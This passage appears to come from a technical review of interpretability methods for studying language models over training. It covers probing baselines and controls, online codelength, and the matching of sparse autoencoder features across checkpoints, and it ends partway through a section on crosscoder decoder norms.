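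A probe trained on labels shuffled among all the examples should do no better on new examples than always guessing the most common class. If it does, information has leaked from the test set. Shuffling labels only within groups can also isolate a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict, from a hidden state in a model's chain of reasoning, whether patching that state into another run would succeed. Patching early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale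 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### What an untrained network preserves

A network with random weights transforms a sentence arbitrarily but usually preserves information about its words. Each word still produces its own pattern of numbers, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which patterns belong to nouns. Random layers can also help the probe, because they mix in information from neighbouring words.

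*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measured this by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. The table gives probe accuracy for the word vectors and for the first layer above them.

| Attribute | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
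| Grammatical dependency | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Semantic role | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |

For dependencies, a probe on the trained layer scores 13.1 points higher than one on the word vectors, but a probe on the random layer already gains 9.4 of those points. Without the random layer as a baseline, a reader would credit training with the whole gain.

In a study of training, the natural baseline is a probe of the untrained network, at step 0. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues argue in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) that any improvement over an untrained model must come from the representation, because the probe's own ability is the same for both. They compared RoBERTa models trained on between one million and 30 billion words, and rescaled the scores for each attribute so that the worst model (usually an untrained one) had 0 and the best had 1. On this scale,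 models achieved 90% of the improvement in syntax with only about 10 million words.

This argument rules out the probe as the source of the improvement, but the network may only have become better at recognizing words. Its word vectors and layers are all random at step 0, whereas Voita and Titov and Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors in their random baselines. A rise in accuracy from step 0 therefore includes the effect of whatever the network learned about individual words. A researcher can isolate what the layers above have learned by also probing a baseline that combines each checkpoint's word vectors with random layers.

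### Description length

Probe accuracy can't rise much further once it reaches 97%, and the grammar scores of ALBERT and RoBERTa levelled off within the first fifth of training. Codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels, can still change after accuracy levels off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a version of codelength from Voita and Titov in which the sender transmits the probe as well as the labels. Voita and Titov's other version, the online code, uses an ordinary probe and doesn't transmit it.

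The sender divides the labels into blocks and sends the first block uncompressed. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ*i* log₂ p*i*(block *i* + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and p*i* is the probability that a probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block.

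For example, take 100 labels with two classes, in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. Encoding the first block takes 10 bits. Suppose that at a late checkpoint, the probe trained on the first 10 labels gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8. Encoding that block then takes 0.32 bits per label, or 9.7 bits in all. The probe trained on the first 40 labels gives each correct label in the third block a probability of 0.95, so that block takes 4.4 bits and the total is 24.1 bits. At an earlier checkpoint, the probability is only 0.6 in the second block but again 0.95 in the third, so the total is 36.5 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the one at the earlier checkpoint needed more examples.

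In ELMo, part-of-speech accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the trained and random layers, but the online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random one. In the control task, a large probe on the word vectors was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was longer for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was never shorter for them. The ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy also changed with the probe's random seed, but their ranking by code length did not.

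The MultiBERTs' part-of-speech code kept shrinking after the F1 score had levelled off, and these results support the view that this reflected a real change in the hidden states. The information became easier to extract, though we can't tell from the code alone whether it was information about grammar or word identity.

Researchers should compare total lengths. Zhang and colleagues split the total into the bits needed to describe the probe and the bits needed for the labels given the probe. They found that the first part was generally lowest for untrained models, because a probe that can learn almost nothing takes few bits to describe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) notes that the version that transmits the probe also depends strongly on the assumed default distribution of the probe's weights. However, Voita and Titov found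 that both versions gave similar results for ELMo. The total also grows with the number of labels, so lengths from different datasets aren't comparable. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing each length as a percentage of the length at step 0.

### Can a hidden state add information?

Pimentel and colleagues make a more basic objection to probing. They define the information that a hidden state R carries about a label T as the mutual information,

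I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The network computes its hidden states from the sentence S, and processing can't create information about the label, so I(T; R) can't be greater than I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, it is also possible in principle to work back from the hidden states to the sentence. No information has then been lost either, and the two quantities are equal.

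The argument applies to every checkpoint, including the untrained network at step 0, provided that different sentences get different hidden states. With a perfect probe and unlimited labelled data, accuracy would therefore be the same at every checkpoint. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the distinction between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task, and recommend using the most accurate probe available.

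They acknowledge one reply, which is that a trained network makes the information easier to extract. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, turned this idea into a measure by limiting the number of labelled examples, N:

I*N*(R → T) = H*N*(T) − H*N*(T | R)

Both terms are now average prediction errors in bits after training on N examples. The first is the error of a predictor that uses only label frequencies, and the second is the error of a probe that also uses the hidden states. The difference is zero when N is zero. It can become negative, since a probe trained on few examples may overfit and do worse than the simple predictor. This happened with BERT on dependency labels. As N grows, the difference approaches the ordinary mutual information if the probe is flexible enough.

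In their experiments, part of speech was much harder to extract from random word vectors than from fastText vectors, but in English the gap nearly closed as the number of examples grew. The two sets of vectors contained about the same information, but a probe needed more examples to extract it from the random ones.

I think this reply succeeds, but it changes the meaning of a probing curve. The curve tracks how easily a particular probe, trained on a particular number of examples, can extract the attribute. Giving the probe more examples may raise the scores of early checkpoints more than those of late ones, which would move the onset earlier even though the checkpoints are the same.

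### When a flat curve misleads

A probe can score low even when the hidden state contains the information. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular, and a second coordinate does the same for the verb. Subject and verb agree at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and disagree at (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates the two pairs. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of all four cases ends up with zero weights and gives every sentence a probability of 0.5, although the two coordinates determine the answer exactly. If the network later develops a separate direction for agreement, the probe's accuracy will jump from 50% to 100% at that point, even though the hidden state already contained the information.

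The same difficulty explains why linear probes on the Othello network were less accurate at classifying discs as "black or white" than as "mine or yours". A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as agreement depends on both subject and verb.

A probe with a hidden layer can find information that a linear probe misses, but it is also better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends. The simplest probe, which multiplies pairs of hidden states through a single matrix, scored 89.0%, and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. They conclude that the simple probe misses some of the syntactic information. But the larger probe also scored 92.0% on a control task with random rules such as "always choose the first word". After they adjusted both probes for selectivity, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, so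 it is uncertain how much information the simple probe missed. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a clearer failure on question answering. Their linear probes stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing for most of training, so the accuracy curve can't show when the model learned that skill.

### Reporting an onset

"The model learned part of speech by step 2,000" is too vague to check. A better report, with invented numbers, would be: "A linear probe on layer 8, trained on 5,000 labelled words, first beat a words-only classifier by 5 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000, on words absent from its training examples." This version specifies the probe, the number of training examples and the onset rule, and gives the interval between checkpoints instead of a single step.

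The report should also include the probe's score at step 0 and its score on random tags at every checkpoint. If accuracy reaches its ceiling early, the report should give the codelength too. Repeating the analysis with other probe seeds and, if available, other training runs shows how much of the apparent timing is due to chance. If accuracy on an attribute never rises above its baseline, the researcher should say which other labels and nonlinear probes she tried before concluding that the network hadn't learned the attribute. Even with good controls, the onset shows only when a probe could extract the attribute, not when the network began to use it.

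## Separate sparse autoencoders and how their features are matched

Several groups have used sparse autoencoders instead of probing for labelled attributes. They fit a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint in a series to see which features appear, last and disappear. The hard part is deciding whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at the next.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

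A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes an activation for every feature in its dictionary, and a decoder, which uses the active features to rebuild the hidden state. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use this standard form:

f*ᵢ* = ReLU(w*ᵢ* · (h − b) + c*ᵢ*)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the hidden state and ĥ is its reconstruction. Feature *i* has an encoder vector w*ᵢ*, a constant c*ᵢ* and a decoder direction d*ᵢ*, while the vector b is the same for all features. Training adjusts these numbers to lower the following loss, averaged over many hidden states:

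Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of every activation, so the autoencoder uses few features for each hidden state. Xu and colleagues keep every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the activations and double the lengths of all the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

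In the earlier triangle of features, the directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the encoder vectors equal the decoder directions and all the constants are zero. If only A is active, at strength 2, the activations after ReLU are 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state (2, 0) exactly. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87). Interference halves both activations, so the decoder outputs (0.25, 0.43), which is half as long as it should be.

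*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the L1 penalty also pulls activations below their true values. With λ = 0.4, rebuilding (2, 0) exactly gives a penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Lowering the activation to 1.8 adds 0.04 of reconstruction error but cuts the penalty to 0.72, for a total of 0.76. A TopK autoencoder avoids this problem by keeping the K largest activations, setting the rest to zero, and minimising only the reconstruction error. Its drawback is that K is the same for every hidden state, although some contain more information than others.

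Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, found that their TopK autoencoders had lower reconstruction error with a larger K or a larger dictionary. They warn that too large a value of either may split one concept among several features, while too small a value may merge several concepts into one feature. Feature curves omit whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so studies of training should report the reconstruction error at every checkpoint.

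Some features never become active, and these dead features tend to stay dead because they receive little or no training signal. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) fitted a dictionary of 512 features, of which only 211 were ever active, and one of 1,024, of which only 122 were. This happened even though the implementation let extra features take part in some training updates and periodically revived features that had been inactive for a long time. A dead feature is a fault in how the dictionary was fitted and isn't evidence that the network has lost a concept.

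### Two fits to the same checkpoint

The numbering of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Swapping feature 7 with feature 4,000, along with their encoder and decoder vectors, doesn't change the autoencoder's reconstructions. Feature 7 at one checkpoint may therefore be unrelated to feature 7 at the next. Separate fits also don't learn the same set of features, so renumbering isn't enough to match them.

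Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted two autoencoders to the same layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. When they fitted nine autoencoders to Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical fit had no partner in any of the other eight.

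Studies that compare autoencoders from different points in training need to know how many features two autoencoders share when both are fit to the same checkpoint. Suppose a researcher fits one autoencoder at step 100,000 and another at step 110,000, and finds that they share 42% of their features. Two autoencoders fit to a single checkpoint could have shared the same percentage, so her result is not evidence that the network changed between those steps.

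Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger values of K, and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. This may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier results with overlaps above 90% for GPT-2, from smaller dictionaries without TopK.

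In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few features were close to that average. Many had a match in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group had a match in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower firing rate.

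The unstable features from one fit spanned much the same subspace as those from another, so they were not simply noise. If the network uses a whole plane, one fit may describe it with two directions and the next fit with two others. Someone tracking features would then see two disappear and two new ones appear, although the plane has not moved. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls matching error-prone because of this dependence on the seed, and instead fits a crosscoder to all checkpoints at once.

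### Matching by direction or by activation

Researchers who do match separate dictionaries need a measure of similarity. One option is the cosine between two features' decoder directions, which requires only the autoencoders' weights. Another is the correlation between the two features' activations on the same text:

r = Σ*ₛ* (a*ₛ* − ā)(a′*ₛ* − ā′) / √(Σ*ₛ* (a*ₛ* − ā)² · Σ*ₛ* (a′*ₛ* − ā′)²)

Here a*ₛ* and a′*ₛ* are the activations of the earlier and later features at token position *s*, and ā and ā′ are their averages.

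*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have the same decoder direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. Both cases are possible even if the autoencoders reconstruct every hidden state perfectly.

If the rotating triangle makes a quarter turn anticlockwise during training, feature A ends up along (0, 1). Its cosine with its old direction is 0, but its cosine with B's old direction is 0.87. The new B has the same cosine with the old C, and the new C with the old A. Matching by decoder cosine would therefore pair every feature with the wrong partner, and all three pairs would pass a cut-off of 0.7. Matching by correlation would pair every feature correctly, with r = 1, because the activations have not changed.

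Correlation has problems of its own. A rare feature may be active only a few times in the sample, so its correlation is unreliable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that activations often differ between fits even in settings where the dictionaries seem fairly stable. And a feature may split. Suvorikova and colleagues consider a feature that one autoencoder represents as a single entry and another divides among several, each active on its own share of the inputs. Their activation measure is

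similarity = E[a a′] / √(E[a²] E[a′²])

where E is the average over inputs. For each part, it equals the square root of that part's share of the original's squared activation. If a feature splits into two equal halves, each half has a similarity of √0.5, or 0.71, to the original. If it splits into five equal parts, the figure is 0.45. The correlation r is nearly the same for features that are rarely active. With a cut-off of 0.5, one-to-one matching would record the first split as one survival and one birth, and the second as one death and five births.

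Suvorikova and colleagues propose a comparison that can match one feature to several. It weights each feature by its average squared activation, then transfers the weights of one dictionary to the other while keeping the mismatch between features low. A feature that splits into halves counts as half matched to each. They tested this on autoencoders trained with different seeds, and it could also help compare checkpoints.

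### How a pairing rule creates births and deaths

After choosing a measure, researchers must decide which features to pair. The table gives invented similarities between two features at an early checkpoint and two at a later one.

| | Later feature X | Later feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Earlier feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

A greedy rule takes the highest similarity first, so it pairs feature 1 with X. That leaves feature 2 to pair with Y, at a similarity of 0.30, for a total of 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs 1 with Y and 2 with X, for a total of 1.65.

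Suppose the researcher accepts only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5. Under the greedy rule, feature 2 has no partner and counts as dead, while Y counts as newly born. Under the Hungarian algorithm, both features survive, so the death and the birth are due entirely to the pairing rule.

The Hungarian matching may be wrong. It breaks up the closest pair in the table to raise the total, but feature 1 may have become X while feature 2 faded away. The choice of method seems to matter less in large dictionaries than in this example. Paulo and Belrose compared the Hungarian algorithm with taking each feature's nearest neighbour and found almost the same fraction of shared features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found nearly identical sets. But each comparison used autoencoders fitted to a single model, and features may be harder to tell apart across distant checkpoints.

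Matching errors accumulate over a long series. If matching correctly links 90% of surviving features at each transition, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the features that survive five transitions have unbroken histories. The other 41% appear to have vanished, and may seem to reappear as new features under different numbers.

### Studies that do without matching

Inaba and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing populations of features. They studied a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. At each checkpoint, they fitted a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 features and K = 32 to the middle layer, using Wikipedia text in both languages. For each feature, they collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. They classified a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of its texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

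Most features were mixed at first and responded to seemingly random fragments. English and Japanese features became more common in the middle of training. Mixed features then increased again, but many now responded to the same meaning in both languages. One was active where an English or Japanese text defines a term. Inaba and colleagues also sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand. The share that responded to a single word or token rose first, followed by the share that responded to a broader concept, while uninterpretable features declined.

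They concluded that the model learned each language separately before connecting them. Because this design doesn't follow individual features, it can't confuse one with another, but it also can't show whether a feature for an English word later expanded to include its Japanese equivalent or whether a new feature replaced it. The automatic language labels also put early noise and late translation pairs in the same mixed category, so telling them apart requires reading the texts. With only 100 hand-labelled features, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

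Sawmya and colleagues instead fitted one autoencoder, to the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B, and applied it to 25 checkpoints. They used the hidden state of the last token in each of 26,074 exam questions. The autoencoder had 512 features, with only one active at a time. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share increased by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points, rose by 55.9 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%.

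A fixed dictionary keeps its feature numbering, but like a frozen probe it can miss concepts that lay along other directions earlier in training. The early values may therefore be low only because the hidden states had not yet moved to their final positions. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the temporary fall might reflect the representations being reorganised, which would also fit this explanation.

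They also compared school subjects. For example, they found activity for economics from the start but none for business until around step 10,000. Two of the three features that best match each subject are the same for both. These shared features must have been inactive early on, since business showed no activity, so the early activity for economics came from the few features the subjects do not share. This is weak evidence that the network learned economics first.

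### Passing the weights from one checkpoint to the next

Xu and colleagues developed SAE-Track, which trains a series of autoencoders on successive checkpoints. The first starts from random weights and trains on hidden states from checkpoint 0. Each later one starts from the previous one's weights and trains on hidden states from the next checkpoint. Features therefore keep their numbers from one autoencoder to the next, and the later autoencoders need little training. In an example on Pythia 410M, the first autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million.

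The method assumes that hidden states change slowly. Xu and colleagues show that one training step moves a hidden state by at most about η × L × G, where η is the learning rate, G is the largest size of the gradient, and L measures how strongly the hidden state depends on the weights. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times the one-step bound if the learning rate stays the same. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder.

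To measure how a feature forms, they first find the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the final checkpoint. They then take the hidden states of the same 25 tokens at an earlier checkpoint *t* and compute

M(*t*) = average similarity among the 25 − average similarity among random tokens

where similarity is the cosine between two hidden states. For a small example with three tokens, suppose the pairwise similarities at the end of training are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with an average of 0.8. If random tokens average 0.3, then M is 0.5. At an early checkpoint, the same three tokens might average 0.35 and random tokens 0.25, so M is only 0.1.

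Features for single tokens usually had high values from the start, which is unsurprising because hidden states identify words even before training. Features for broader concepts started low, rose gradually and levelled off. One feature that initially responded to every use of "firm", including "hold firm", responded mainly to companies by the end. The measure only tracks progress towards the final grouping, so it would miss a concept that formed early and later disappeared.

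It can also fail when all hidden states become similar. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, random tokens had an average similarity close to 1. If that average is 0.98, M can't exceed 0.02, however well the feature has formed. The curve then drops sharply for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Xu and colleagues also compared each decoder direction with its final direction. The similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training, and levelled off late. Some directions kept turning after the texts that activated the feature had come to share one meaning. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes for chosen attributes. The probes' subspaces kept moving after their accuracy had levelled off.

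The inherited weights may create some of the continuity. Each autoencoder starts from the previous solution and trains only briefly, so a feature may stay near its old direction even if training from scratch would have found a different one. Starting weights can strongly influence which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in one large public collection had started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why other researchers had matched features between its layers so successfully.

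As a control, Xu and colleagues fitted the autoencoders in reverse order, from the last checkpoint to the first, and obtained similar curves. This is good evidence that the order of fitting did not produce the trend. But each autoencoder in the reverse series also started from the weights of the one before it, so the control can't rule out that features look continuous because of these inherited weights. Training autoencoders from scratch at a few checkpoints would test this better. Researchers could also continue training the autoencoder on a single checkpoint and measure how far its directions move, to separate drift in the autoencoder from drift in the network.

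This problem affects the formation measure less, because the version above compares the network's own hidden states and needs an autoencoder only to choose the 25 tokens at the end. The finding that concepts form gradually is therefore better supported than the histories of individual feature numbers. Xu and colleagues report that some feature numbers change meaning and that strict tracking from the first checkpoint to the last is impractical.

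### About fifty features that persist

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, fitted autoencoders independently, without inherited weights, and matched their features by correlation. They studied Pythia 160M and 410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) and four layers per model. Each TopK autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, with K = 32. They ran the Hungarian algorithm on each pair of successive checkpoints and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

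A feature counted as persistent if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Only 51 features in the 160M model and 49 in the 410M model qualified, compared with 2,408 and 4,114 active features at the end of training. Of these persistent features, 73% in the 160M model and 59% in the 410M model were present by step 1,000. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

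Stecher and colleagues call the persistent features a scaffold and argue that later features develop around it. They linked a broad feature to a narrower one in another layer when most of the tokens that activated the narrower one also activated the broad one. By the end of training, chains of these links connected the persistent features to 64% of active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger. Because the links are based on features occurring together, they don't show that the earlier feature caused the later one to form.

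To test whether the network depends on the persistent features, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from all four layers. They compared the result with two control groups of about the same size, one of broad features that were less persistent and one of narrow features (those at the bottom of the hierarchy) matched for layer and firing rate. The table gives the increase in prediction loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

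| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5. Removing the persistent features one at a time showed no comparable difference between broad and narrow ones.

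At step 1,000, the persistent features' activations already correlated strongly with their final activations, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into the final autoencoders, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more in each case than when they removed the features. They conclude that the network first settles what these features respond to and adjusts their directions later.

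They also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist. A logistic regression on six properties, such as how broadly a feature was active, reached an AUC of 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. An AUC of 0.80 means that, given a random feature that will persist and a random one that won't, the regression ranks the persistent one higher four times out of five.

### How strong is the case for a scaffold?

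The early dates are partly due to how persistence is defined. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three checkpoints, which is too few to count as persistent, so every persistent feature must appear by step 40,000. Stecher and colleagues show that stricter definitions make the pattern stronger. If a feature must appear at all six checkpoints, 100% are present by step 1,000, but this is true by definition because step 1,000 is one of the six.

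The burst of early change is also hard to measure with refitted autoencoders, because each new fit produces some births just by starting from different weights. The gap between steps 1,000 and 10,000 is nine times as long as the gap before it, so a constant number of spurious births per fit would by itself make the rate per step fall ninefold. That is much less than the fortyfold difference, but later gaps are even longer and would lower the rate further.

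In the 160M model, the ablation results do not clearly separate persistent from non-persistent broad features, since their intervals overlap between 0.51 and 0.90. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, especially when both tests use the same text, but Stecher and colleagues do not give an interval for the difference itself. The gap of about 91-fold that they report between persistent and narrow features has little meaning, because the effect of removing the narrow features was indistinguishable from zero.

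The 410M results are stronger evidence that persistence matters, with removal effects of 0.52 against 0.14 and narrow intervals. But in this model, removing narrow features did more harm than removing non-persistent broad ones, the opposite of the smaller model. Breadth alone therefore does not explain how much the model relies on a feature. Firing rate might explain it, because Stecher and colleagues matched the broad control group for layer, number and place in the hierarchy, but not for how often its features were active.

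In the smaller model, the effect on loss also comes mainly from persistent features that are hard to interpret. Removing 19 that mostly responded to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese or Japanese characters and similar material raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings such as discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). Stecher and colleagues argue that the scaffold is more than a by-product of how the model splits text into tokens. Their results give little support for this, because removing only the interpretable features had no measurable effect on the loss.

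The ranking of activations before directions has a similar problem. Stecher and colleagues accepted a match only if the activations correlated and set no condition on the directions, so their method selects features with stable activations. The drift in direction is more credible, because Xu and colleagues also found it using a method that favours stable directions.

Predictions of persistence are more useful for ranking features than for picking out the ones that will persist. In the smaller model, 3,198 features were active at step 1,000, and 37 of them became persistent. The 37 features ranked most likely to persist included only 4 of these, though that is nine times as many as expected by chance.

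The predictor may also have learned which features are easy to find again. Broad activity was among its strongest signals. Of the features that had appeared by step 1,000 in the smaller model, 43% of those with the broadest firing patterns lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that, even in a network that never changed, features that return across seeds are active more often and matter more for prediction. Some of the 50 features may therefore persist because they appear in every fit, whatever happened during training.

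The autoencoders' short training makes this more likely. Stecher and colleagues report 4,000 steps with 64 hidden states each, which comes to 256,000, but they give 128,000 tokens in their appendix. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and still found only 42% overlap. They also found that overlap rose with training time.

The study also excludes most features, because it counts only those active on at least 0.5% of tokens. With K = 32 and 49,152 features in the smaller model, the average feature is active on 0.065% of tokens, so the cut-off is nearly eight times the average. At the end of training, the counted features made up about 1.2% of the dictionaries. The rest may have had quite different histories, and they probably include features for narrow concepts.

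One mass disappearance does seem to be real. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of the 160M model fell from 612 to 39. Stecher and colleagues examined the hidden states without an autoencoder and found that they had collapsed into far fewer dimensions. Ten times as much autoencoder training gave almost the same number of active features at the end. The model's prediction loss kept falling throughout, so the disappearance did not mean the model was getting worse.

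Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds and a larger training budget. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12% between seeds, and the difference between persistent and non-persistent features in the 410M model appeared every time. However, different seeds could produce similar numbers of persistent features without finding the same ones. Matching the features of two autoencoders trained separately on the same checkpoint, with the same cut-off of 0.5, would show how many persistent features are reproducible and how many births and deaths come from refitting alone.

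## One dictionary shared by all checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to several checkpoints at once. Each feature has a single activation shared by all the checkpoints and a separate decoder direction for each one, so researchers don't have to match features across checkpoints afterwards. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders to compare the layers of a model, and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and presented its results as preliminary. The design also suits training checkpoints, because it needs only several hidden states for the same token.

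### From autoencoder to crosscoder

Suppose a researcher runs one text through several checkpoints. Each token then has a hidden state h*ᵗ* at every checkpoint *t*. The crosscoder has an encoder vector w*ᵢᵗ* for each feature at each checkpoint, and adds up the results before applying ReLU:

f*ᵢ* = ReLU(Σ*ₜ* w*ᵢᵗ* · h*ᵗ* + c*ᵢ*)

Every decoder receives the same activations and rebuilds the hidden state of its own checkpoint:

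ĥ*ᵗ* = b*ᵗ* + f₁d₁*ᵗ* + f₂d₂*ᵗ* + f₃d₃*ᵗ* + …

In the rotating triangle from earlier, feature A points along (1, 0) at one checkpoint and along (0, 1) at the next. If A is active at strength 2, the two hidden states are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose each feature's encoder vector at each checkpoint is half its direction there. A's activation is then 1 + 1 = 2, while B and C each get −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. Multiplying A's activation by its decoder direction at each checkpoint reconstructs both hidden states exactly. Matching separate dictionaries by decoder cosine paired every feature in this example with the wrong partner, but the crosscoder needs only one entry for A, whose two decoder directions show how the feature rotated.

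Lindsey and colleagues consider a feature the same in two places if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. A crosscoder therefore matches features by their activations while it learns the dictionary.

### Why the decoder norm falls where a feature is absent

Xu and colleagues kept the decoder directions of their separate autoencoders at length 1. A crosscoder leaves the lengths free and penalises each activation multiplied by the length:

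Loss = Σ*ₜ* ‖h*ᵗ* − ĥ*ᵗ*‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* f*ᵢ* Σ*ₜ* ‖d*ᵢᵗ*‖

Inflating the norms therefore gains nothing, and the relative norms can show how much the feature contributes at each checkpoint.

Suppose a feature has activation 1 on its inputs, and the best reconstruction at some checkpoint needs a vector of length *s* from it. If the feature's decoder norm at that checkpoint is *n*, the checkpoint adds (*s* − *n*)² + λ*n* to the loss. This sum is lowest at *n* = *s* − λ/2, or at *n* = 0 if *s* is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with *s* = 1 gets a norm of 0.8. An absent feature has *s* = 0 and gets a norm of zero, but so does a weak feature with *s* = 0.1, even though it is present.

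The exact zeros depend on adding up the norms separately. If the penalty were instead on the length of one long vector made by joining a feature's decoder vectors, the weak feature would get a norm of about 0.08 when the norm at another checkpoint is 1. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that crosscoders with this joint penalty do not produce features exclusive to one model.

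### Reading a norm curve

These invented norms belong to one feature, scaled so that the highest is 1.

| Step | 0 | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 34,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

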